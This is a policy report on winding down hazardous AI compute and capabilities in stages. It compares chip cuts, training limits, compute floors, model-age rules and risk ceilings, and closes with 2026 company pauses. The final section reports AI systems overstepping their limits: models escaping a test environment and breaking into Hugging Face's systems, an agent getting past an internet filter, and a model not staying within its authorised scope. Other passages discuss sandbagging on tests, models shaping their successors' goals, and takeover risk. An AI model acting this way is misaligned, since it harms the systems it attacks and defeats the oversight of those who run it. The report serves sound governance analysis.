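# Winding down hazardous AI compute and capabilities in stages

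## What a wind-down is and where it would start from

A wind-down of AI is a planned, staged reduction of a hazardous capability, or of the computing power behind it, to below its present level. Most published proposals for restraining AI would slow or stop its growth, and only some would reduce what already exists. States have previously reduced warships, missiles, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases in stages. AI is harder to reduce because, although inspectors can count the hardware, anyone with access to the software can copy it.

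### Terms and units

AI systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Compute is the processing power those chips supply. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and researchers measure a computing job by the total number of FLOP it takes. That total doesn't depend on how long the job runs, so in principle 50,000 chips can do the job of 100,000 in twice the time.

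The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips to load them can run the model without repeating the training.

AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. This report uses the definition in *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The rate for Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPU v7s count as about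 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, in data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That much power could supply about 1.5 million average American homes, so one H100-equivalent, with its cooling and networking, uses roughly as much power as one home.

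### Freeze, cap, pacing and wind-down

A freeze halts an activity at its present level and removes nothing, as the temporary training pauses at AI companies in 2026 did. A cap sets a ceiling and lets everything under it continue. The standard example is the ban on new training runs above 10^24 FLOP proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI. Pacing slows the arrival of more capable AI without stopping it. A government could do this by making certain categories of research proceed more cautiously, an option that Barnett (2026) mentions in *The Closing Window*. A wind-down lowers the present level. States might, for example, disconnect a tenth of their AI chips each year and let a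 rival's inspectors confirm it.

Real proposals mix these, which causes confusion, so it helps to ask which quantity each proposal would reduce. The training ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose is below what developers already use. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. Their agreement would reduce new training by barring anyone from training another model on that scale, but it would not reduce existing capability, because current models would stay in use and the chips would keep running. Their plan also has stages, but these add controls until the full agreement is in place rather than remove chips or models.

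Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same chip monitoring whether it wants to slow, steer or halt AI development. A wind-down would need that monitoring too, along with some proof that what one side removed has stayed removed.

### The starting point in late 2026

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to enter service after sale, or about 12 million if they take two. Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, gives a figure of 17.1 million by early 2026, with 29.6 gigawatts of power going to AI data centres in late 2025. All these totals are rough estimates. Epoch works from financial reports, company statements and press coverage, its 90% ranges mostly span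 a factor of about two, and it does not subtract retired chips.

For a wind-down, the growth in compute matters more than the exact total. Capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which would put cumulative sales at around 30 million H100-equivalents by that point. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in a single quarter of 2026, more compute than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. The yearly growth in new capacity has fallen since the surge of 2023, but the capacity chipmakers add each quarter still doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On that trend, the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, according to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*.

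If governments removed half of all AI chips tomorrow but left the factories running, and deliveries kept to the 2.6-fold path, new chips would replace the lost ones in about five months. A lasting reduction in the stock of chips therefore has to include a limit on new ones.

Bogaart and colleagues write that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also counts chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries. Its two separate methods both gave totals near 2.8 million, which ChinaTalk considers reliable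 only to within an order of magnitude. A treaty requiring China to cut its compute by 20% would therefore lack an agreed baseline.

Ownership is narrow as well. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone held about a quarter. The companies that own chips are often not the ones that build the most capable models with them, though. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly everything from cloud providers. Epoch AI gives these estimates of what the five largest frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) were using in December 2025:

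| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents. That is a little under 40% of the compute that was running if 16 million were in service, and about half if only 12 million were. Epoch judges that the five companies probably had less than half. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller AI developers, to running models that anyone can download, and to uses such as the recommender systems that pick posts for an Instagram feed. Much of an equal percentage cut across all chips would therefore fall on work outside the five companies that train the most advanced models.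 An order to switch off the chips OpenAI uses would in practice go to the companies that rent them to it.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* lists very few critical suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the wafers that do the computing and joins them to the memory, a step called advanced packaging. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's supply of that memory and of advanced packaging in 2025. China's main alternative, Huawei, will probably produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

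This concentration exists mostly because chips are so hard to make. Barnett describes chipmaking as among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, with new manufacturing methods taking decades to mature. Even the lithography machines come from very few suppliers. He concludes that tracking new chips looks considerably easier than finding the ones already sold. That seems right, and it suggests that a wind-down would have more control over future supply than over the existing stock.

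### Why the hazard does not shrink in step with the chips

Halving the number of chips would not halve the danger, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run it afterwards.

Even if states eliminated 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, the remaining 200,000 would still be enough for two training runs at the top of Barnett's range. Alternatively, those chips could run 20,000 copies of a model at once, if each copy needs ten chips (a round number for illustration). Preventing large training runs requires denying any one developer a big enough group of chips for long enough, but stopping people from running an existing model would require the cut to reach clusters of a few chips. The weights of the largest freely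 available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

A recent experiment suggests what a small amount of inference can do. When a software maker publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it to work out the flaw and target users who haven't installed it yet. Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, try this in an offline test environment. Bogaart and colleagues report that it compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. The researchers could not repeat the result on Chrome, so this is evidence about one browser and one kind of attack. Still, no plausible cut in the world's total compute would prevent someone from running a $1,000 job.

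Other hazards do depend on volume. Barnett worries most about models that could automate AI research, since they could rapidly improve AI methods through inference alone. More copies running on more chips would presumably do more research. Ordinary commercial use also takes a lot of compute. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference, for around a billion users. A bulk reduction in compute could therefore limit the total work AI systems do, even where it could not stop one person from running one copy. Barnett adds that the sharp difference between training and inference is a feature of current methods and may become less clear.

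The unit of account causes trouble of its own. H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic, and running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch has built a separate index for agentic inference, meaning the running of models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The Russian technology site ixbt.com summarised the results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026): between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for peak arithmetic. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the arithmetic. A country with that same mix of chips could scrap everything except its Blackwells, report truthfully that it had cut its compute by half, and keep nearly three quarters of its ability to run AI agents. (The index is a calculation from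 hardware specifications; in a check on one real model, the newest Blackwell system reached about half the predicted speed.)

The first question about each scheme below is therefore whether a given cut reduces any hazard, and if so, which one.

### Why anyone would go gradually

Barnett treats a complete shutdown of AI compute, the obvious response to a serious hazard, as a last resort because it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models. It would be for cases where states do not trust any subtler way of monitoring chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of world output. An overnight shutdown would strand that investment and cut off everyone who had come to rely on the systems.

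It would also be very hard to agree on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would likely take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses made in 2025 by people who want a halt, but they explain why a government would hesitate to give up its whole position in exchange for a promise. A small first step risks less, and each side can see whether the other has taken it before going further.

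But the drawbacks of a slow wind-down depend largely on how fast AI methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest estimate, if states removed half of the compute over a year, the remainder could do one and a half times as much as the original stock could at the start. States would have to remove two thirds each year just to keep capability from rising, and at the upper estimates no gradual schedule could keep up. Barnett thinks restraint that lasts more than a few months would also need some limits on research, and a slow wind-down presumably would too.

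A published timetable also gives everyone advance notice. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A schedule spread over years leaves them plenty of time to do so. Companies that stand to lose revenue get the same notice. Barnett lists these companies' influence and society's growing dependence on AI among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain the technology, and he considers the dependence harder to undo.

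Barnett prefers never training catastrophically dangerous models, which he considers far cheaper than containing them afterwards. A wind-down that begins once such a model exists is too late for that. It would be partly finished for years, with some chips gone and others still running, while companies lose money and governments suspect each other of cheating. The second question for every scheme is therefore whether its cuts would hold when money or trust is short.

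## Choosing what to reduce

Anyone designing a wind-down has to choose a quantity to reduce. Chips are the easiest to count, but governments want to reduce risk, which nobody can measure directly. Other possible targets are closer to the hazard than chip counts are, but the closer a target is, the more inspectors have to rely on judgment.

Most of the targets below appear in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Its list covers the supply of compute, how companies divide their compute, measured capability, the use of AI to do AI research, and assessed risk. A government could apply a percentage limit, an absolute limit, a tax or a ban to any of these, and the choice between a percentage and an absolute limit matters a lot.

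The hazards need separating too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes three in a 2026 report on automated AI research. New capabilities in areas such as hacking or virology could arrive before defences do. Developers could lose control of their systems. A company whose private models far outclass the public ones could gain a great deal of power. Misuse of models already in circulation is a fourth hazard, which most of these targets don't address.

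### Chips in service and chips on order

Inspectors would verify a reduction in the stock of chips by counting H100-equivalents in data centres. Owners can cheat by hiding some chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) identifies unmonitored compute as a risk if algorithmic progress continues, since the same hidden chips could then do more each year.

An owner can also comply honestly without giving up anything that matters. Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses half for research and half for customers. If the government orders a 30% cut, the developer can take all 300,000 chips from its customers and continue its research unchanged. A target for the total number of chips lets the owner choose which work to give up. It also doesn't stop small-scale misuse of downloaded models.

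To limit production, inspectors would count new chips as they leave the factory. Barnett would let only monitored data centres receive them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also considers a worldwide moratorium on making new AI compute. A moratorium would stop the stock from growing. The stock would then shrink only as chips wore out, and the remaining chips could still do everything they can do now. Buyers could also stockpile chips beforehand, and a designer could sell a chip that falls just short of the legal definition of an AI chip.

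*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers one estimate of how much a limit on compute supply would slow AI. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the paper's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. The evidence for this is narrow, consisting of a roughly linear relation between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon within two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

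*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is less encouraging. It catalogues past improvements in AI methods, calculates what fraction needed less compute than a given cap would allow, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The two results are compatible if a shortage of chips holds back the largest models while researchers go on finding better methods with small ones. In that case, a supply limit would delay frontier models, but the number of chips needed to build something dangerous would keep falling.

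### The size of training runs

A limit on training runs caps the FLOP that go into one model, and the total depends on which activities officials count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defines development as curating data, training models, testing them and building scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools. If a rule covered only the final training run, a developer could move compute into generating better training data and report fewer FLOP.

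The form of a compute cap affects how people get around it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* distinguishes a cap on the operations someone may use in a given period from a cap on the hardware they may hold. Researchers can respond to a hardware cap by running their machines for longer, and to a cap on operations by looking for methods that need fewer operations.

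For that reason, a training limit tends to come with limits on research. Barnett would restrict both research that raises general AI capabilities and research into distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists bans on specific lines of research, surveillance of researchers' computers, and instructions to AI models not to help with AI research. These measures are far more intrusive than counting chips, and an open society might well refuse them.

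A training limit restricts future capabilities more directly than chip cuts do, but it leaves existing models in use. Barnett writes that if one of those models proved catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference. They could look for prohibited work, such as weapons development, or confirm that chips run only approved models. They would have to monitor even small clusters, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

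### The share of compute that goes to AI research

AI companies divide their compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The AI Futures Project would regulate this division first, as part of a plan for the United States with four options: a stopgap, compute floors, a model-age rule and a risk ceiling. None of these would remove any chips. The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the most demanding, but it advises governments to adopt either the floors or the model-age rule, not both.

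The stopgap requires companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers and to leave any excess idle. This freezes frontier capability and is attractive because auditors only have to confirm that nothing else is running. Companies could still prepare by generating training data in advance, and their human researchers could keep making inference more efficient. The stopgap also leaves no compute for safety research, because allowing some would force auditors to distinguish safety work from capabilities work. The group believes the US government could impose this with almost no preparation. Commenters on the AI Futures Project post disputed that, since no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or caps on capability.

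Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled these rules in a series of working papers, taking several inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The model covers a takeoff, the period from an AI that can automate software engineering (the Automated Coder) to one that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's own assumptions are that compute doubles every six months, that half of it goes to capabilities research, and that safety research makes every later model less dangerous. He uses the model to compare the rules under those assumptions, and his results aren't forecasts or the AI Futures Project's projections.

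*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading AI company with a rival that starts six months behind and never slows down. If the leader shows no restraint, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere is 80%. A stopgap 12-month pause, with all compute going to customers, reduces it only to 71%. If the leader pauses for the same time but moves its research compute into safety work, the chance falls to 29%, so most of the benefit comes from how the company uses the freed compute. Both results assume that the danger ends once one side completes the takeoff. If the rival's own takeoff remains dangerous after that, the chance of a catastrophe is almost the same under either pause, at 96% for the first and 94% for the second.

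#### Compute floors

After the stopgap, the government could set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company gives at least 70% of its compute to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research.

The publication rule exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and most projects mix the two. A company that used its safety allocation for capabilities would have to fund all the work itself and share the results with its competitors. The group would start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked. Companies could instead donate the compute to outside safety organisations. They would also publish their code by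 default, except for approved omissions such as code that reveals a model's design. However, this requirement may lead companies to keep their production code out of safety experiments, making the experiments less informative about the systems they actually run.

The inference floor also has a loophole. An outside firm could buy inference, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back to the developer. A developer could also train on its customers' conversations. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on any data they retain from running inference for outside customers. Auditors inside the companies would check that they comply.

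These floors would require drastic changes at some companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If its compute is divided in the same proportions as its spending, that company would have to raise the share serving customers from at most 27% to 70%.

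The group projected the effect with the latest version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach milestones from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The group assumed that the floors begin at the Automated Coder milestone and that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective share for capabilities research 10%. The path without regulation uses the median assumptions of two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Under these assumptions, the takeoff slows considerably, but most of the extra time comes while the AI is still relatively weak.

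A formula in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a sense of scale. With his numbers filled in, the length of the takeoff in months is

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)),

where x is the percentage of compute in capabilities research. At 50% the takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving the share to 25% stretches it only to 22.1 months. The AI Futures Project's effective 10% gives about 28 months. If all the safety compute leaked into capabilities research, the effective share would be 30% and the takeoff would last about 21 months, so the assumption about leakage accounts for most of the delay.

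The response is weak for two reasons. First, Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a 90% cut in research compute slows the work by a factor of only about three. Second, the floors are percentages of a growing total. If compute doubles every six months, a 5% share contains as much compute after 20 months as a 50% share did at the start. Such a floor therefore cuts research compute steeply on the first day, then lets it grow past its old level. This paces research compute and reduces it only temporarily. To wind research compute down for good, a government would need to set an absolute limit on it or stop total compute from growing.

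In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan also considers a developer that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, and leaves capabilities research alone. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, but no capability is delayed, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. This result depends on safety research working about as well as he assumes.

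None of these divisions of compute deals with misuse of existing models. The stopgap and the floors may make it somewhat worse, since both direct more inference to outside customers.

### Measured capability

A government could regulate test results instead of inputs. The AI Futures Project suggests a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but with private tests added and more weight on risky skills. Under its proposal, the government would use the score mainly to monitor capabilities, and would tighten the compute floors if capabilities rose too fast under them. Auditors would need to test companies' internal models as well as their public ones.

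Companies might deliberately train their models to do badly, a practice known as sandbagging. The group expects auditors to catch this by training a model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability. AI auditors could also search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. Both methods seem plausible while auditors have full access, but much less so without it.

Honest measurements can also disagree. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A rule that tightened when progress accelerated would have been triggered by Anthropic's benchmarking but not by Epoch AI's.

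A single score also doesn't show which dangerous skills a model has. Two models with the same overall score could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a pathogen. IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. A ceiling on capability can stop a company from releasing a stronger model, but nobody can reduce the capabilities of one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

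### AI that does AI research

The next target is the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which makes a takeoff fast. Evidence that this feedback has begun is mixed. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget improved it by 23%. But IFP finds only limited evidence that partial automation is speeding up AI progress overall.

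The AI Futures Project's model-age rule would let companies use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still use their newest models to serve customers. A stricter government could ban AI from AI research altogether, and a more complicated rule could cap the capability score of the models that researchers use.

Because models would reach the public before their developers could use them for research, the rule would narrow the gap between private and public AI. None of the other three options acts so directly on concentration of power. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. It has the most effect when progress is fastest, since a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest ones. The group hopes this will win over sceptics, because anyone who doubts that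 AI will speed up AI research should expect the rule to be a small burden.

The group's model projects faster progress than under the compute floors at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. The size of the slowdown depends on the length of the lag. In Gan's model (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026), it takes a lag of 21 months to produce one year of delay, so a nine-month lag would produce much less.

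To enforce the rule, auditors would look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but companies could argue over each one. One reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that it is hard to say when a model's training ends. Companies often keep adjusting a model after release, and under a strict reading each adjustment would restart the nine months. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up in models without real-world feedback on whether they behave as intended.

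IFP proposes a looser approach, in which officials would identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would lead it to shift staff and compute towards serving customers, developing new applications or doing safety work. IFP accepts that AI might still improve much faster under this approach than it does today. The approach therefore suits a government worried about sudden jumps in AI capabilities better than one that wants less AI.

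### Assessed risk

The AI Futures Project considers a ceiling on risk the best of its four options if a government can carry it out well. Several independent assessors would get the same access to a company as its employees have. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. It could then require each company to stay below, for example, 1% existential risk per month.

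This gives companies reasons to do more than slow down. If a model tried to shape its successor's goals, the company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model. Companies might also agree to use safer methods that need ten times as much compute, because everyone's assessed risk would fall. A company with strong evidence of safety could move ahead, which would give it more time to work with capable models.

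The 1% comes from the group's illustrative example. In it, assessors estimate an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and judge that regulation could lower that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake. The group divides the 40% among three companies over the 18 months and gets an average of roughly 1% a month each.

The arithmetic works for a takeoff of about that length. If the three risks are independent, the chance of getting through one month safely is 0.99³, or about 97.03%. Cumulative risk after n months is 1 − 0.9703ⁿ, which reaches 40% after about 17 months. But the ceiling is meant to lengthen the takeoff. If it added a year, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would accumulate a total risk of about 60% over 30 months. To stay at 40%, they would have to average about 0.57% each a month.

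The group also says that the monthly maximum should exceed the average, because the early months carry less risk. That makes sense, but the maximum alone then does little to limit total risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan sets a combined ceiling of about 4.9% a month for three companies. Over 30 months, that would permit a cumulative risk of 77%, although the policies he simulates stay far below it. He notes that a limit on cumulative risk would bound the total directly, which seems the better design.

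Either number is very high by the standards of other industries. The group compares its 1% with American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate.

Measurement is the bigger difficulty. The ceiling requires numerical estimates of risk, but the group cites an outside assessment of AI companies by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that contains none. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and assessors who look only at the coming months may undervalue long-term safety research. Gan adds that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. If it is half as productive as he assumes, holding his ceiling delays development by 25 months instead of 12, and if it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months. With compute floors,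 the delay stays the same and the risk changes instead.

### Slowing down early or late

The AI Futures Project criticises its own compute floors for slowing AI down at the wrong stage. With a constant share of compute for research, most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels. The group would rather have that time near the end of the takeoff, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are clever enough to help with safety research and government. In Gan's scenario, too, three quarters of the danger of going at full speed comes in the last three months.

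In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a risk ceiling works better than a model-age rule if the leader's rival is ignored, but worse if the rival keeps racing. With the rival ignored, the ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the age rule lowers it to 68%. With the rival included, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the age rule. Both rules slow the leader late, so the rival catches up when both developers have very dangerous systems. Compute floors at the AI Futures Project's settings, 5% for capabilities research and 25% for safety, lower the global chance to 41%.

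I would not be surprised if this result depended heavily on the rival's behaviour, which Gan fixes in advance.

The AI Futures Project would relax its ceiling if China sped up, but Gan's ceiling doesn't respond in that way. His ranking also matters less if the rival's own takeoff remains dangerous after the leader finishes, because the chance of catastrophe is then 86% with the floors, 97% with the age rule and 99% with the ceiling. Still, the AI Futures Project concedes that spending the extra time at lower capability levels might be good if a competitor can easily steal a company's models or copy them by training on their answers.

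All of this assumes that delay improves safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan also considers the case in which safety research achieves nothing. Slower development then only adds months with dangerous systems in use, so compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the age rule raises it by 16.8.

The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk ceiling but considers compute floors harder to abuse. The floors apply the same percentages to every frontier company, so a government can't use them to punish one it dislikes. Officials could still take a bribe to ignore forbidden research, but the violation would be fairly clear-cut and easier to expose. A risk ceiling relies on assessments that are matters of judgment, so a company that received an unfair one would have no way to prove it. If a government's own companies or a foreign rival distrust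 it, that may be reason enough to choose floors, even though they are a cruder target.

### Matching targets to hazards

| Target | What officials count | Likely way round it | Hazard it mainly reduces | Hazard it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | H100-equivalents in service | Hiding chips; taking the whole cut from customers | Harm that grows with the total amount of AI work | Misuse of existing models on a few chips |
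| Chip production | New chips leaving factories | Stockpiling; chips just outside the legal definition | Faster growth in future capabilities | Anything the present stock can do |
| Size of training runs | FLOP used to develop a model | More efficient methods; compute left out of the count | New dangerous capabilities | Misuse of existing models; AI research done through inference |
| Share of compute for AI research | Percentage of compute by use | Capabilities work labelled as safety; training data bought from customers | Loss of control during a fast takeoff | Misuse by customers; research compute that grows with the total |
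| Measured capability | Test scores | Deliberate underperformance | New capabilities that the tests cover | Untested skills; models already released |
| AI used in AI research | Age or ability of the models that researchers use | Disputes over when training ended and what counts as research | Runaway acceleration; a widening private lead | Misuse of public models; progress by human researchers |
| Assessed risk | Assessors' estimates | Pressure on assessors | Loss of control, if the estimates are sound | Risk from unregulated rivals; dangers the assessors miss |

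## Cutting back inside a company

OpenAI and Anthropic cut back parts of their own work during 2026, the closest thing so far to a trial of partial reductions in AI. In most cases, a company briefly froze one kind of work. In others, it kept a model from the public or limited who could use the model's most dangerous functions. The companies stopped jobs but did not remove chips, so none of these episodes was a wind-down of compute.

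Developers train a large model in two main stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Many of these tasks involve tools, meaning software that the model operates, such as a web browser. A company can pause one stage while the other continues.

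### OpenAI in July and August

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to find out, according to Fortune (2026). It then deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack. The deactivation came closer to winding down an existing capability than anything else the two companies did in 2026, although a company can reload a deactivated model as long as it keeps the weights.

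OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running any job in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon opened a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

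A second trigger was Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

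On 18 August OpenAI disclosed two more cutbacks. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it extended its monitoring and attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses. It was also holding back its largest planned RL run for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to produce the evidence OpenAI wanted before starting the largest run. OpenAI said in its newsletter that this was not a pause on all research, training or products. The largest run started on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

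OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment (that the models behave as their developers intend) before that run, but its August announcement didn't say how much evidence would be enough. The new monitoring rules are more precise. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule covers RL and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack.

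This monitoring may reduce OpenAI's research more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer with that overhead could run about a sixth less of the monitored work for as long as the rule lasted, while a two-week pause takes up only 4% of a year.

OpenAI decided internally when all this work could resume. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was not a certification that training was safe to restart.

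### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

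It is unclear how much training this stopped. Pretraining needs no tools, so if the phrase about tool use applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the same episode more broadly, saying that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models so that it could do safety and security work. It uses the past tense but gives no end date, so the pause seems to have ended after anywhere from a few days to about nine weeks.

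Engineering work outside model training slowed too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. KTVU's chronology of the year's incidents, published with the news of 30 November, lists the halt but no later release.

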